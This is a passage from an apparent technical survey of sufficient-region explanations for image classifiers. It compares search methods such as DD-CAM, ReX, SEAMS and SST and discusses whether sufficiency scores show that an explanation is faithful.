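After two failures, the search moves from two groups to four, so tests 3 and 4 hide only two patches each. It ends with the beak and the wing after 11 tests, compared with 64 for trying every possible set. For this classifier, hiding each patch in turn and restoring it if the label changed would have taken only six tests. Delta debugging saves tests on larger images with small sufficient sets, where one test can eliminate half of the patches.

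The last two tests guarantee that no single remaining patch can be removed, because hiding each one on its own left a region that was not enough for the classifier's label.

Khadka and colleagues also use a faster version for networks such as ResNet-50, whose last layer adds up contributions from its inputs. This version tests each input once, and they state that the guarantee still holds, but it can fail. Suppose three inputs contribute +3, +2 and −4 to the lead of "bird" over its only rival, so "bird" leads by 1. Hiding either the first or the second changes the label, so the search keeps both. Hiding the third raises the lead to 5, so the search discards it and stops. But the first input alone gives a lead of 3, so the second is unnecessary. Repeating the pass until nothing changes would fix this.

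A bigger limitation for our purposes is that DD-CAM removes parts of the network's internal representation rather than pixels. In a convolutional network such as ResNet-50, it switches off feature maps, each of which records where one learned pattern appears in the image. It finds a sufficient set of patterns and averages their maps to produce a heat map. In a vision transformer, it blanks the tokens for individual patches just before the final block. By then, the earlier blocks have mixed information between patches, and DD-CAM always keeps one extra token that has collected information from the entire image. Neither version shows that the highlighted pixels would be enough if we hid the rest of the image.

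Khadka and colleagues compared the heat maps with seven related methods on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and eight classifiers. When they replaced each photograph with its heat-map version, the average drop in confidence for the two vision transformers was 0.083, compared with 0.138 for the best of the other methods. For the three convolutional networks with additive last layers, the difference was small, at 0.139 compared with 0.151. The search took between 1.5 and 2 seconds per image. On 1,000 chest X-rays, 31% of the highlighted area fell inside the boxes radiologists had drawn, compared with 25% for the best of the other methods.

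A minimal set may also be less useful than a larger one. In *Towards Better Model Understanding with Path-Sufficient Explanations*, Luss and Dhurandhar (2021) argue that minimal sets are often too sparse to judge a classifier by, since a classifier has to give some label even to a blank image. Their search instead returns a series of sets, each contained in the one before it and each keeping the label, so a user can follow the explanation as it shrinks.

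### Building a set from its parts

We can also start with everything hidden. Beam search, which Ribeiro and colleagues use to find anchors, first tests every superpixel alone and keeps the few most promising. It extends each of these by one more superpixel, again keeps the best few, and continues until a set passes. With 50 superpixels and ten candidates kept per round, each round after the first takes at most 490 tests. The search will miss a good set if all the smaller sets leading to it score poorly. For example, if a beak and a wing produce the label only when shown together, the search might discard both in the first round.

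ReX, the tool that Kelly and Chockler used, avoids this by testing combinations from the start. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, describe how it works:

1. Divide the image at random into four rectangles and run the classifier on all 15 combinations, with everything else masked.
2. Give each rectangle a "responsibility" score, which is 1 divided by the number of rectangles in the smallest minimal sufficient combination that includes it. A rectangle that is enough alone scores 1, and two that are enough only together score 0.5 each.
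3. Split the useful rectangles into four again and repeat. If two rectangles are needed together, keep one visible while splitting the other.
4. Stop when a rectangle covers fewer than ten pixels or all four pieces have the same score.
5. Repeat the process from 20 random starting divisions and average the scores for each pixel.
6. Reveal pixels from the highest score down until the original label comes back.

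Repeating the division matters because a single division can cut through the important region. If a bird sits in the exact centre, all four rectangles may be equally necessary, so the first division doesn't show where to look. For a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of it, one division gave a crude map, while ten gave two clear peaks, one on either side of the person. After 100 divisions, the strongest peak was at the rear tyre, which was enough by itself for the classifier to label the image "bus".

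The last step guarantees that the final region keeps the label with the chosen fill, because ReX has just run the classifier on it. The region may not be minimal, though, because ReX keeps a pixel with a high average score even if the pixels revealed after it have made it unnecessary. An auditor could run a backward search on the result, which would take fairly little compute because the region is already small.

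Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with eight other methods on three classifiers and four collections of images, using the same final step to extract a region from every method's map. On ImageNet photographs with ResNet50, the average region covered 3.3% of the image for ReX, 4.9% for Grad-CAM, 6.5% for LIME and 66.9% for KernelSHAP. ReX took about six seconds per image in total, and Grad-CAM took about four. Grad-CAM requires access to the network's internals, while ReX requires only the label. For a vision transformer, the ReX regions were much larger, at 16.9%.

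They also placed black patches over ImageNet photographs, without changing the label, to see whether the regions would avoid them. With ResNet50, an average of 97% of each ReX region lay outside the patch, compared with 89% for LIME. KernelSHAP scored 92% while revealing two-thirds of the image, so a region chosen at random would probably score about the same, which makes ReX's result less impressive.

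### Adjusting a soft mask

All of these searches reveal or hide each part completely. A soft mask instead gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1, so a pixel at 0.7 blends 70% original and 30% fill. Small changes to the mask then cause small changes in the classifier's confidence, so a computer can calculate which way to adjust all 50,176 numbers at once. This requires access to the network's gradients, which measure how its output responds to small changes in its input.

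Fong and Vedaldi introduced this kind of mask in 2017, and Dabkowski and Gal trained a second network in the same year to produce a mask in a single pass. A recent version is SEAMS, from Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*. It gives each pixel $i$ a positive number $u_i$ and calculates the mask as

$$M_i = \min\left(1,\; \alpha\,\frac{u_i}{\bar u}\right)$$

Here $\bar u$ is the average of all the numbers, and $\alpha$ is a budget for how much of the image to keep. Suppose an image has four pixels with the numbers 7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the budget is 0.25. The average is 2, so the first pixel gets 0.875 and the others get about 0.06, 0.04 and 0.03. Raising one pixel's number increases the average, which lowers the values the other pixels get. Most values end up close to 0 or 1 without any rule that forces them to.

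The fill comes from the photograph itself. It blends a heavily blurred copy with a copy that SEAMS has rotated, swirled and recoloured at random. In each of 2,000 steps, SEAMS makes four filled images with new random distortions, also crops and recolours the results, and adjusts the mask and the budget to reduce

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(c(\tilde x) - c(x))^2\right] + 2\alpha$$

where $c(x)$ is the original confidence and $c(\tilde x)$ the confidence in the filled image. Because the gap is squared, a mask that makes the classifier more confident than before counts as an error too. SEAMS can also preserve a network's internal description of an image instead of its confidence in one label.

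Trędowicz and colleagues tested SEAMS's masks by keeping the top 10% of pixels and filling the rest with ROAD's averages of neighbouring pixels. The average confidence in the label was 74.2% for ViT-B/16 and 76.3% for DeiT-III-B/16, both vision transformers. DAVE, the best of the nine other methods, reached 56.4% and 58.9%. SEAMS uses a different fill when it searches for masks, so the masks don't work only with the fill used to find them.

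Searching for longer made this score worse. On 100 images, average confidence was 79.6% with 50 steps and 73.1% with 500. A longer search produces a sparser mask, in which most pixels have values near zero, so there is little basis for choosing which of them to add to reach the full 10%. The score therefore depends more on ranking pixels well than on finding a small sufficient set. The shorter search is also about ten times faster, at 4.9 seconds per image.

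SEAMS guarantees neither that the final mask keeps the label nor that it is minimal. When Trędowicz and colleagues repeated the search on the same image with different random seeds, the pixels that both masks kept made up about 60% of those that either one kept. They also warn that a mask is sufficient only with the fill used to find it. This is a concern here because blur can leave some of the evidence in place.

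### A guarantee for most images

Alkhatib and Lowry's guarantee covers a population of images rather than a single image. Their method can use maps from any attribution technique, and it decides how much of each map to reveal using conformal prediction, a standard way of setting error rates from past examples.

One method starts with a set of calibration images. For each image, it finds the highest cut-off at which the classifier still gives the same label when only the pixels whose scores reach that cut-off are revealed. It then chooses one common cut-off, low enough that about 95% of the calibration images have their own cut-off at or above it. In a new image, it reveals every pixel whose score reaches the common cut-off. Another version uses whole superpixels instead of individual pixels.

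The guarantee assumes that the new image and the calibration images are independent draws from the same distribution, so an auditor who calibrates on scans from one hospital can't rely on the guarantee at another.

When this assumption holds, the new image's own cut-off is at or above the common one with a probability of about 95%, in which case the revealed region contains a set of pixels that keeps the label. But the region usually contains other pixels as well, and revealing more pixels can make a classifier drop a label, so the proof doesn't establish that the whole region is sufficient.

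Alkhatib and Lowry tested five attribution methods and four ways of setting the cut-off on six image collections, using classifiers based on ResNet50 and filling hidden pixels with zeros. The published figures for one collection, of playing cards, appear to be misprinted. Across the other five, only 29 of the 100 combinations of method, cut-off and collection kept the label in at least 95% of test images. KernelSHAP accounted for 17 of these, and it usually revealed about 95% of the image.

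FastSHAP, which trains a network to produce attribution maps quickly, generally gave the smallest regions. The table shows its results with superpixels and a target of 95%.

| Images | Average share revealed | Label kept |
|---|---|---|
| Ten kinds of animal | 24.4% | 93.0% |
| Dogs and cats | 36.1% | 94.9% |
| Ten ImageNet labels | 36.7% | 96.0% |
| 37 pet breeds | 56.6% | 90.5% |
| 102 kinds of flower | 94.8% | 92.7% |

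These regions are several times larger than those from ReX, partly because one cut-off has to work for nearly every image. Lowering the target to 85% reduced the average region for the ten kinds of animal to 14.2%. But an auditor can check any particular image by running the classifier once on the region to see whether the label stays the same with that fill. The population guarantee is most useful to someone who wants to fix a procedure in advance and can't search each image separately.

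### Proofs about small changes

Testing cannot prove that a label stays the same under every possible change to the hidden pixels, because the possible changes are endless. A neural network verifier, a program that analyzes the network's calculations, can sometimes prove it. We fix the revealed pixels, allow every hidden pixel to change by up to a small amount, and use the verifier to check whether any such image gets a different label. It either finds one or proves that none exists.

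To find a minimal set, we go through the pixels one at a time. If the verifier proves that the label stays the same when this pixel can change along with those already left free, we leave it free too. Otherwise, we fix it. One pass is enough because if the label isn't guaranteed when some pixels can change, letting more pixels change can't make it guaranteed.

The difficulty is the number of possible on-and-off patterns of the ReLU units. Once we know which units output zero, the network is a linear formula and easy to analyse. But 100 units can have up to $2^{100}$ patterns, and ordinary image classifiers have far more units. Verifiers avoid checking most patterns separately, but the problem is still hard in the worst case. Bassan, Eliav and Gur note that researchers have mostly computed such explanations for small neural networks and simpler models such as decision trees.

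Such a proof covers only small changes. If no small change anywhere in the image alters the classifier's label, even the empty set passes, but this does not show that the classifier ignores the image. The size of a verified set therefore depends on where the classifier is sensitive to small changes, as well as on which regions it uses.

### Networks that output their own sufficient sets

Bassan, Eliav and Gur train a network to output a label and a sufficient set together, which avoids a separate search for each image. They call this "sufficient subset training", or SST. The network outputs a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and the pixels that reach 0.5 form the revealed set. During training, the network processes each image twice, first intact and then with the hidden pixels altered. Training penalizes a wrong label, a second label that differs from the first, and revealing too many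 pixels.

The main experiment altered the hidden pixels with an adversarial attack, which looks for small changes likely to change the label. SST was then compared with searches on ordinarily trained networks. The last column shows how often the label survived such an attack when each hidden pixel could change by at most 0.12.

| Method, on ImageNet | Average share revealed | Time per image | Label survived |
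|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 20.3% | 119 s | 88.9% |
| SIS | 0.15% | 262 s | 77.3% |
| Fong and Vedaldi's mask | 79.0% | 267 s | 90.9% |
| SST | 0.46% | about 0.0001 s | 80.9% |

SST is much faster after training, and its sets are very small. But nearly one in five failed under attack, and surviving an attack doesn't prove that a set is sufficient, since a stronger attack might succeed. The comparison also favours SST because its network was trained on this kind of attack and the others were not.

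Training the network this way lowered its accuracy by 4.7% on ImageNet and 1.96% on CIFAR-10, but raised it by 0.15% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It also takes at least twice as much computation as usual training and, like other retraining, doesn't help explain a classifier already in use.

Further tests on MNIST show that sets that are sufficient under one definition often fail under another. Sets from anchors kept the label 97.5% of the time under attack and 91.1% of the time when random values replaced the hidden pixels, but only 16.1% of the time when the hidden pixels were set to zero. For SIS, the figures were 98.1%, 90.7% and 46.1%. SST networks trained for each condition did well on their own tests, but their average set covered 0.65% of the image with random values, 1.42% under attack and 23.69% with zeros.

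## What do sufficient regions show about how classifiers decide?

A sufficient region of one photograph applies only to a single decision. With regions from thousands of photographs and several classifiers, we can ask broader questions, such as whether a classifier needs many pieces of evidence together or whether any one of several is enough.

### Keeping the label and keeping the confidence

Kelly and Chockler add two categories to sufficient and necessary pixels. A complete set is both sufficient and necessary, and in their main results it must also give at least the original confidence. Adjustment pixels are the extra ones needed to match that confidence exactly.

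Their program finds a complete set using two copies of the image, one with every pixel set to 0 and one intact. It reveals pixels in the first copy in order of rank and hides the same pixels in the second. It continues until the classifier gives the first copy the original label with enough confidence and no longer gives the second copy that label. The program then adds adjustment pixels until the confidence matches the original to four decimal places. It starts with low-ranked pixels if the complete set made the classifier too confident, and with high-ranked ones otherwise.

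The washbasin photograph shows how much these sets can differ. The classifier's confidence was only 0.04 on the sufficient set but about 0.76 on the complete set, and hiding the complete set changed the label to "toilet seat". Adding the adjustment pixels brought the visible share of the image to 82% and lowered the confidence to the original 0.6, although the classifier labelled those pixels "washbasin" when it saw them alone.

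Kelly and Chockler ran this on the classifiers ResNet50, MobileNet and Swin-T, a transformer. They used about 4,000 ImageNet photographs and the PASCAL VOC and ECSSD collections, and always set hidden pixels to 0. They also replaced ReX's pixel ranking with rankings from LIME and Grad-CAM.

| Ranking | Share of image that kept the label | Share that matched the confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ReX | 4% | 53% |
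| LIME | 14% | 54% |
| Grad-CAM | 5% on ResNet50, 61% on Swin-T | 59% |

Grad-CAM's sufficient sets averaged 2,561 pixels on ResNet50 and 30,465 on Swin-T. ReX found much smaller sufficient sets for Swin-T, so the Grad-CAM result doesn't show that the transformer needs most of the image. Grad-CAM builds its map from a network's internal layers, so its pixel ranking can be good for one design and poor for another.

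The last column also does not show that classifiers use about half of each image. Matching a confidence to four decimal places is a strict requirement, and a complete set that overshoots, as in the washbasin photograph, needs extra pixels to bring the confidence back down. The three rankings differ greatly in how quickly they recover the label but end within six percentage points of each other, so the final figure probably depends little on how well a method finds the important pixels. The results do show that a region can keep the label while leaving out most of what determines the confidence.

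The label a classifier gives to the rest of an image after a complete set is hidden is also informative. For a photograph of a colobus monkey, ResNet50's label changed to "guenon", another monkey. The hidden pixels were around the muzzle, so the rest of the photograph was still enough for some kind of monkey, and the muzzle determined which kind. Hiding the complete set in the ladybug photograph changed the label to "leaf beetle". The photograph that MobileNet had wrongly labelled "ox" gave a stranger result, "moped".

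### When more of the photograph undoes the label

The classifier's label changed from "ladybug" to "eft", a young newt, when a few more pixels were visible. This is an example of non-monotonicity. When the hidden pixels are filled in a fixed way, a set of visible pixels can be enough for the label even though a larger set containing it is not.

A sufficient region is enough for the label when everything else is set to 0, but the classifier originally saw it surrounded by the rest of the photograph. Getting "ladybug" in both cases doesn't establish that the classifier relied on the same evidence both times. Tidying up a sufficient region, for example by drawing a box around it or rounding it up to whole patches, creates a new region that needs its own test.

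Kelly and Chockler also define a stronger kind of sufficiency, in which the label must stay the same no matter which other parts of the photograph are visible. Checking this exactly is rarely possible. With 10 of 49 patches revealed, there are $2^{39}$ (about 550 billion) ways to choose which of the others to reveal. Their program follows a single order of pixels and stops at the first success, so it doesn't check them all. An auditor could instead enlarge the region at random many times and report how often the label stays the same.

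Non-monotonicity also affects how sufficiency relates to necessity. If one region is enough for the label whatever else is visible, and hiding a second region changes the label, the two regions must overlap. Otherwise, we could hide the second while the first stayed visible, and the label would have to both stay the same and change.

This argument fails with a fixed fill. The earlier made-up classifier answers "bird" if there is a beak, or if there is a wing and no propeller, and the photograph has all three. The wing alone is enough for the label when the rest of the image is empty. Hiding only the beak loses the label, because the propeller is still there. So the wing is sufficient and the beak is necessary, even though the two regions don't overlap. An auditor can therefore find the sufficient and necessary regions in different places without either test being wrong.

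### One image, several sufficient sets

Shitole and colleagues searched all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs for separate sufficient regions like the three in the goldfinch photograph, using VGGNet and a grid of 49 patches. They counted a set of patches as sufficient if it kept at least 90% of the original confidence. For 80% of the photographs, ten patches (about a fifth of the image) or fewer were enough.

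The study's widest search found an average of 1.87 sufficient sets per photograph when the sets could not overlap, and 4.51 when two sets could share one patch. These averages support the claim that one image usually has several sufficient sets, but the published figures are inconsistent. In one table, the most common number of non-overlapping sets is two, while in another, 79% of photographs had only one.

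The number also depends on how sufficiency is defined. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, object that a set can pass a confidence threshold even if the classifier ranks another label first. If the threshold is 90% of the original confidence, this can happen only when the original confidence is below about 0.56. Above that, a set that passes gives the original label a confidence over 0.5, so no other label can score higher. Their own rule requires the original label to rank first but allows very low confidence.

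Kawano, Kutsuna and Sano (2024), in *How many views does your deep neural network use for prediction?*, also require only that the label stay the same. Their program finds one sufficient set, hides it, and looks for another in what remains, repeating this until the remainder no longer gets the label. They call these sets "minimal sufficient views". In one photograph that ResNet-101 labelled "Egyptian cat", they found six, including one with the right eye and the stripes on the face, one with the left ear, and one with stripes on the body. When all six were hidden, ResNet-101 changed the label to a kind of butterfly.

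That number depends partly on the search. When Kawano and colleagues divided the same photograph in different ways, they found three, seven or eight views. They advise caution in interpreting the views of any single image.

Shitole and colleagues arrange sufficient sets of patches in a "structured attention graph", which starts with up to three sets that overlap as little as possible. Below each set, the graph shows the smaller sets left after removing one patch, with the classifier's confidence for each, and it continues until the confidence falls below 40%. A large drop in confidence after removing a patch shows that the set depends on that patch, even if another sufficient set doesn't include it.

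In a test of the graphs, 60 students had to choose which of two partly covered copies of a photograph the classifier would give higher confidence. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a later summary, reports that the graphs raised accuracy from 57% to 86%. Students who saw an ordinary heat map got 53% or 54% right.

The task suited the graphs because they list the classifier's confidence for partly covered images, and students could click on an answer to highlight the matching parts. In a follow-up with 40 more people, scores were significantly lower when the graph showed only the sufficient sets and not the smaller sets below them. Much of the benefit therefore came from seeing what happens when parts are removed from a sufficient set.

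### Adding up evidence or choosing between alternatives

Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, compared classifiers by removing patches from sufficient sets. They call a classifier "compositional" if its confidence falls gradually as patches are removed. A "disjunctive" classifier can use any of several small sufficient sets, but its confidence falls quickly when the set loses a patch.

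Suppose two classifiers both have a confidence of 0.9 in "bird" for a whole photograph. The first has one sufficient set, a beak, a wing and a tail. Its confidence is 0.9 with all three parts, 0.7 with any two and 0.5 with any one. The second has two sufficient sets, one with the beak and wing and the other with the tail and feet, and its confidence is 0.1 with only one part. Removing parts from the first classifier's sufficient set gives six smaller sets, three pairs and three single parts, that all keep at least half of the original confidence. Removing a part from either of the second classifier's sufficient sets leaves less than half.

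Jiang and colleagues did this count for 13 classifiers on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They used the same grid and threshold as Shitole and colleagues, and filled the hidden parts with a blurred version of the image. They repeated the count for four of the classifiers with hidden pixels set to zero, which they call grey.

| Classifier | Fill | Sufficient sets per image | Patches per set | Smaller sets with at least half the confidence |
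|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Blur | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet50 | Grey | 6.6 | 7.7 | 234 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Blur | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Grey | 9.4 | 7.0 | 769 |
| Swin-T | Blur | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| Swin-T | Grey | 10.0 | 7.0 | 1,374 |
| LeViT-256 | Blur | 12.6 | 5.5 | 254 |
| LeViT-256 | Grey | 11.0 | 6.3 | 235 |

ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network that borrows ideas from transformers. Swin-T and LeViT-256 are transformers, but LeViT-256 learned partly by imitating a convolutional network, a process called distillation. With blur, Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T look highly compositional, while LeViT-256 looks disjunctive. Distillation had a similar effect on another transformer, DeiT-S, reducing its count of smaller sets from 2,408 to 468.

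Jiang and colleagues traced much of the difference to normalization, a step that rescales a network's internal values. Convolutional networks have traditionally used batch normalization, which rescales each channel (the output of one learned filter) separately, while transformers usually use layer normalization, which rescales the channels together. They first reduced the area that ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T process at a time, which lowered the number of smaller sets by about 40%. Switching these modified versions to batch normalization then cut the number from 3,090 to 673 for ConvNeXt-T and from 4,276 to 943 for Swin-T, while accuracy fell by only half a percentage point. With batch normalization, a few channels had much larger values than the others, so losing the evidence behind one of these channels may do more damage.

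These results depend heavily on the fill. Swin-T had 24 times as many smaller sets as ResNet50 with blur, but only six times as many with grey. Swin-T's sufficient sets were also larger than ResNet50's with blur but smaller with grey. The finding that Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T are more compositional therefore still holds, though more weakly, but the comparison of set sizes doesn't. Blur probably exaggerates the gradual decline, because it leaves some of the evidence in place. The grey test didn't include the versions with batch normalization, so we don't know how much of that effect would remain.

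Counting smaller sets is also a weak measure because large sets contain far more of them. A set of eight patches contains 254 smaller non-empty sets, so nine sets of that size contain fewer than 2,300 in total. Swin-T's average of 7,268 must come partly from photographs with much larger sets, or from counting the same smaller set more than once. Measuring the share of smaller sets that keep half the confidence would be fairer than counting them.

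In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues checked whether different classifiers rely on the same regions by using attribution maps made for one classifier to choose which pixels to reveal to another. They scaled the insertion scores so that a fully blurred image scored 0 and the intact image scored 1. Maps made for VGG19, an older network, scored 0.82 on ConvNeXt-T, but maps made for ConvNeXt-T scored only 0.65 on VGG19. They conclude that older networks use a narrower range of features, most of which newer networks also use.

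Results with hidden pixels set to zero make the original conclusion more convincing. The two classifiers scored similarly on their own maps (0.62 for VGG19 and 0.68 for ConvNeXt-T), while the gap between them on each other's maps widened to 0.71 against 0.32. This makes it less likely that the original result arose because ConvNeXt-T copes better with partly hidden images.

### Sufficient sets and accuracy

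We might expect a label to be more reliable if the classifier can reach it in several ways. Kawano and colleagues tested this by counting views for ResNet-101 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. The count doesn't use the correct label. They repeated the count with four fills, and the table gives the share of photographs labelled correctly.

| Fill | 1 view | 2 views | 5 views | 10 or more views |
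|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 53.8% | 80.8% | 90.5% | 93.7% |
| White | 59.5% | 85.7% | 91.5% | 91.9% |
| Black | 62.0% | 85.4% | 89.8% | 91.4% |
| Random noise | 60.4% | 86.0% | 92.3% | 91.9% |

A label is much less reliable when it has only one view, whichever fill we use. Above five views, accuracy clearly keeps rising only when the fill is the average colour. Most of the photographs labelled "pizza" that had more than five views showed typical pizzas with tomato sauce and toppings. Those with a single view showed pizzas without sauce or toppings, or something other than pizza.

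Kawano and colleagues then compared 14 classifiers, from AlexNet to recent transformers, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Classifiers with more views per photograph tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Average confidence had a correlation with accuracy of only 0.50. The number of views could therefore help someone choose between classifiers without labelled images.

The results were less impressive elsewhere. On CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny images with 100 labels, the correlation with accuracy was 0.58 for views and 0.14 for confidence. On distorted ImageNet photographs, it was 0.92 for views and 0.86 for confidence. In the figures that Jiang and colleagues published for their 13 classifiers, the correlation between the number of sufficient sets and accuracy is also weaker, at about 0.56. Their definition is different, and most of their classifiers have similar accuracy,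 which makes a strong correlation harder to find.

These results don't show that having more views causes a classifier to generalize better. The number of views also depends on how well a classifier tolerates hidden regions, and newer classifiers may be both more tolerant and more accurate. The comparison of 14 classifiers filled hidden regions only with the average colour, so a different fill might change their order. Not every view contains good evidence. In one photograph labelled "leaf beetle", some views contained only background.

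Kelly and colleagues looked at the size of sufficient regions instead of their number. They used ReX on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and 15 classifiers, three from each of five families. They measured accuracy on the 500 photographs with known labels.

| Family | Average share of image needed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 5.0% to 8.1% | 88.0% to 89.4% |
| EVA (large transformers) | 5.4% to 7.0% | 89.0% to 89.4% |
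| ViT (transformers) | 9.9% to 15.6% | 87.2% to 90.0% |
| ResNet | 13.4% to 14.4% | 82.8% to 84.2% |
| Inception | 23.0% to 25.0% | 80.0% to 84.0% |

All 15 classifiers needed more of the image on average when their label was wrong. For one ConvNeXt model, the average was 12.2% of the image for wrong labels and 7.5% for correct ones. An unusually large region could therefore be a sign that the label is wrong, but how reliable that sign is for a single image depends on how much the region sizes for correct and wrong labels overlap.

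Kelly and colleagues suggest that the small regions of ConvNeXt and EVA may indicate overfitting, which means learning details that don't carry over to new images, although both classifiers were among the most accurate on photographs outside their training set. They also raise a simpler explanation, that region size reflects how well a classifier works on images that are mostly zeros. A classifier that works poorly on such images needs more of the original to produce the same label, even if it relied on only a small part of the intact photograph.

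### From one photograph to a whole class

A list of regions from thousands of bird photographs is hard to use unless we can describe what they have in common. Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, turn sufficient sets into rules about named parts:

1. People label the parts of a small number of images, such as head, wing and tail.
2. For each new image, a program finds a similar labelled one and copies its part names to the matching superpixels.
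3. A beam search finds sets of superpixels that keep at least 90% of the original confidence when the rest is blurred.
4. The program replaces the superpixels in each set with their part names, giving a rule such as "head, wing and beak".
5. It selects the rule that fits the most images, then the one that fits the most of the remaining images, and so on.

Rathore and Tadepalli applied this to photographs of birds and cars and to ImageNet. They made the rules from 70% of the images in each class and measured how many of the other 30% the rules covered. Some rules also describe how the parts are arranged. In one illustration, "head and body" covers 19% of images, while "head above body" covers 54% because that arrangement can also appear in longer rules that include other parts.

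Copying the part names introduces errors. The names were right for 84% of superpixels on average over 158 classes. If errors were independent, all three names in a set of three superpixels would be right about 60% of the time.

A rule can also have high coverage without being enough for the label. It covers an image if one of that image's own sufficient sets contains the named parts. To test whether the rule is enough, we would need to reveal those parts in many images and count how often the classifier gives the label. Rathore and Tadepalli acknowledge that the same rule may hold for several classes, as "head and wing" could hold for many birds. They also removed background rules from the arrangement-based explanations because they found those rules uninformative. This makes the results easier to read, but an auditor checking whether a classifier recognizes animals by the snow behind them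 would want those rules kept.

### Changing a medical diagnosis

Sufficient regions can also help us find what would change a classifier's label. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* starts with a scan that a classifier has labelled healthy and finds the most similar scan labelled "tumour". It takes the pixel values from that scan's sufficient or complete set and chooses a small rectangle at the same position in the healthy-labelled scan. It then moves the rectangle's pixels towards those values, step by step, until the label changes. If the label doesn't change, it tries a larger rectangle.

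The tests covered 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions that the classifiers had labelled negative. Using complete sets, the method changed the label for 85% of the brain scans and 67% of the skin images while keeping the new image within a fixed distance of the original. Complete sets did better than sufficient ones when only small changes were allowed. When larger changes were allowed on the skin images, two methods based on generative models succeeded more often, but they sometimes produced what looked like a different lesion.

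One of the brain scans contained a tumour that the classifier had missed, and a small change to the image switched the label to "tumour". This result is evidence about the classifier rather than the disease, because the altered pixels don't have to look like a real tumour. The method copies pixel values but not their arrangement, so a successful change may mean that the classifier responds more to brightness in that area than to the shape of a tumour. No one has yet tested whether clinicians find such images useful for checking a classifier.

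## Does a high sufficiency score show that an explanation is faithful?

If a classifier labels a photograph "bird" because of the beak, it should also label other images with the same beak "bird". A sufficiency test checks whether it does. The best argument for trusting a high score is that a wrong explanation would usually score low. Most images that contain a particular piece of sky contain no bird, so if an explanation highlighted only the sky, most ways of filling in the rest of the image would lose the label. The test also relies on the classifier's answers, not on anyone's opinion about what a bird looks like.

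Many tests of this kind assume that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Jacovi and Goldberg identified this assumption in 2020, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a paper about language models, discusses it. The completions of a revealed set are similar inputs in that they share the revealed part.

Using sufficiency scores to judge faithfulness assumes that similar reasoning leads to similar decisions and that similar decisions come from similar reasoning. If the first claim holds, completions that often lose the label are evidence that the revealed parts weren't the whole reason for it. A high score establishes faithfulness only if the second claim also holds, and it often doesn't. A classifier may label one completion "bird" because of its wing and another because of its tail. A low score is therefore better evidence that the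 revealed parts aren't enough than a high score is that they are the reason for the label.

### When the classifier ignores the region

Suppose a classifier responds only to beaks, and an explanation of one photograph highlights the bird's foot. We reveal only the foot and sample realistic completions of the rest of the image. If 95% of images with this foot also have a beak, then 95% of the completions get the label "bird", and the foot scores 0.95. That is high enough for the foot to count as an anchor, even though changing it would never change the label. A better generator wouldn't fix this, just as it wouldn't for the wolf whose snow the inpainter put back.

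*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example with two features. Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two are always equal. The model outputs the first feature and ignores the second. Suppose we reveal only that the second feature is 1. If the completions follow the data, the first feature must also be 1, and so must the output, which makes the second feature perfectly sufficient even though the model ignores it.

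The same thing happens with Shapley values, which divide the difference between the model's output and its average output among the features. Here the output is 1 and the average is 0.5, so the difference is 0.5. With completions that follow the data, each feature gets 0.25. If we instead draw each hidden feature from its overall distribution, regardless of the revealed one, the first feature gets the whole 0.5 and the one the model ignores gets 0.

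Janzing and colleagues argue that this second way of drawing the hidden features is the right one, because an explanation should identify what causes the output. Although a foot in a photograph is evidence that there is a beak nearby, pasting in a foot doesn't add a beak. To find out what some of the classifier's inputs do, we should set those inputs ourselves without letting the others change to match. The hidden features then stay correlated with each other but not with the revealed ones.

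For a photograph, this means keeping the foot and taking everything else from a randomly chosen photograph. Suppose 40% of the photographs in the collection contain a beak, and the pasted foot never covers one. The foot then scores 0.40, the same as an empty revealed set. Any region whose contents don't affect the classifier will also score the same as the empty set. With realistic completions, the foot would score 0.55 higher than the empty set.

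### Should completions follow the data?

The usual objection to breaking the correlations is that it creates inputs that could never occur. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland raised this objection for risk management applications. They argued that testing a model on such inputs can give highly correlated features implausibly large attributions.

The objection is serious for images, because a foot pasted over a street scene is as strange an input as the beagle underwater. But *ExplainerPFN* (2026) notes that realistic completions also have errors, which they inherit from whatever model estimates the distribution.

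In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compare the two kinds of Shapley values in three examples and argue that the right choice between them depends on the application.

In the first, they used health survey data on 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Shapley values that broke the correlations between features gave body mass index no importance, while those that preserved them gave it some, because it is correlated with features the model uses. Giving importance to an unused feature isn't always a mistake. A company might exclude a sensitive feature from a model while other features act as substitutes for it, and Shapley values that preserve correlations can help detect this.

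The second example was a model that predicts whether people will default on loans. Chen and colleagues ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to their average values, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking used Shapley values that break the correlations between features. But this result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model that kind of Shapley value exactly equals the change in the output when the feature is set to its average.

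For the third, they took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The ranking that followed the data recovered more of the 40 genes. The goal was to learn about biology. The trained model had used only some of the genes in each correlated group, so it helped to credit the others too.

Chen and colleagues conclude that most explanations of AI systems should be true to the model. Faithfulness is about the classifier, so a high score from realistic completions isn't enough to show that an explanation is faithful.

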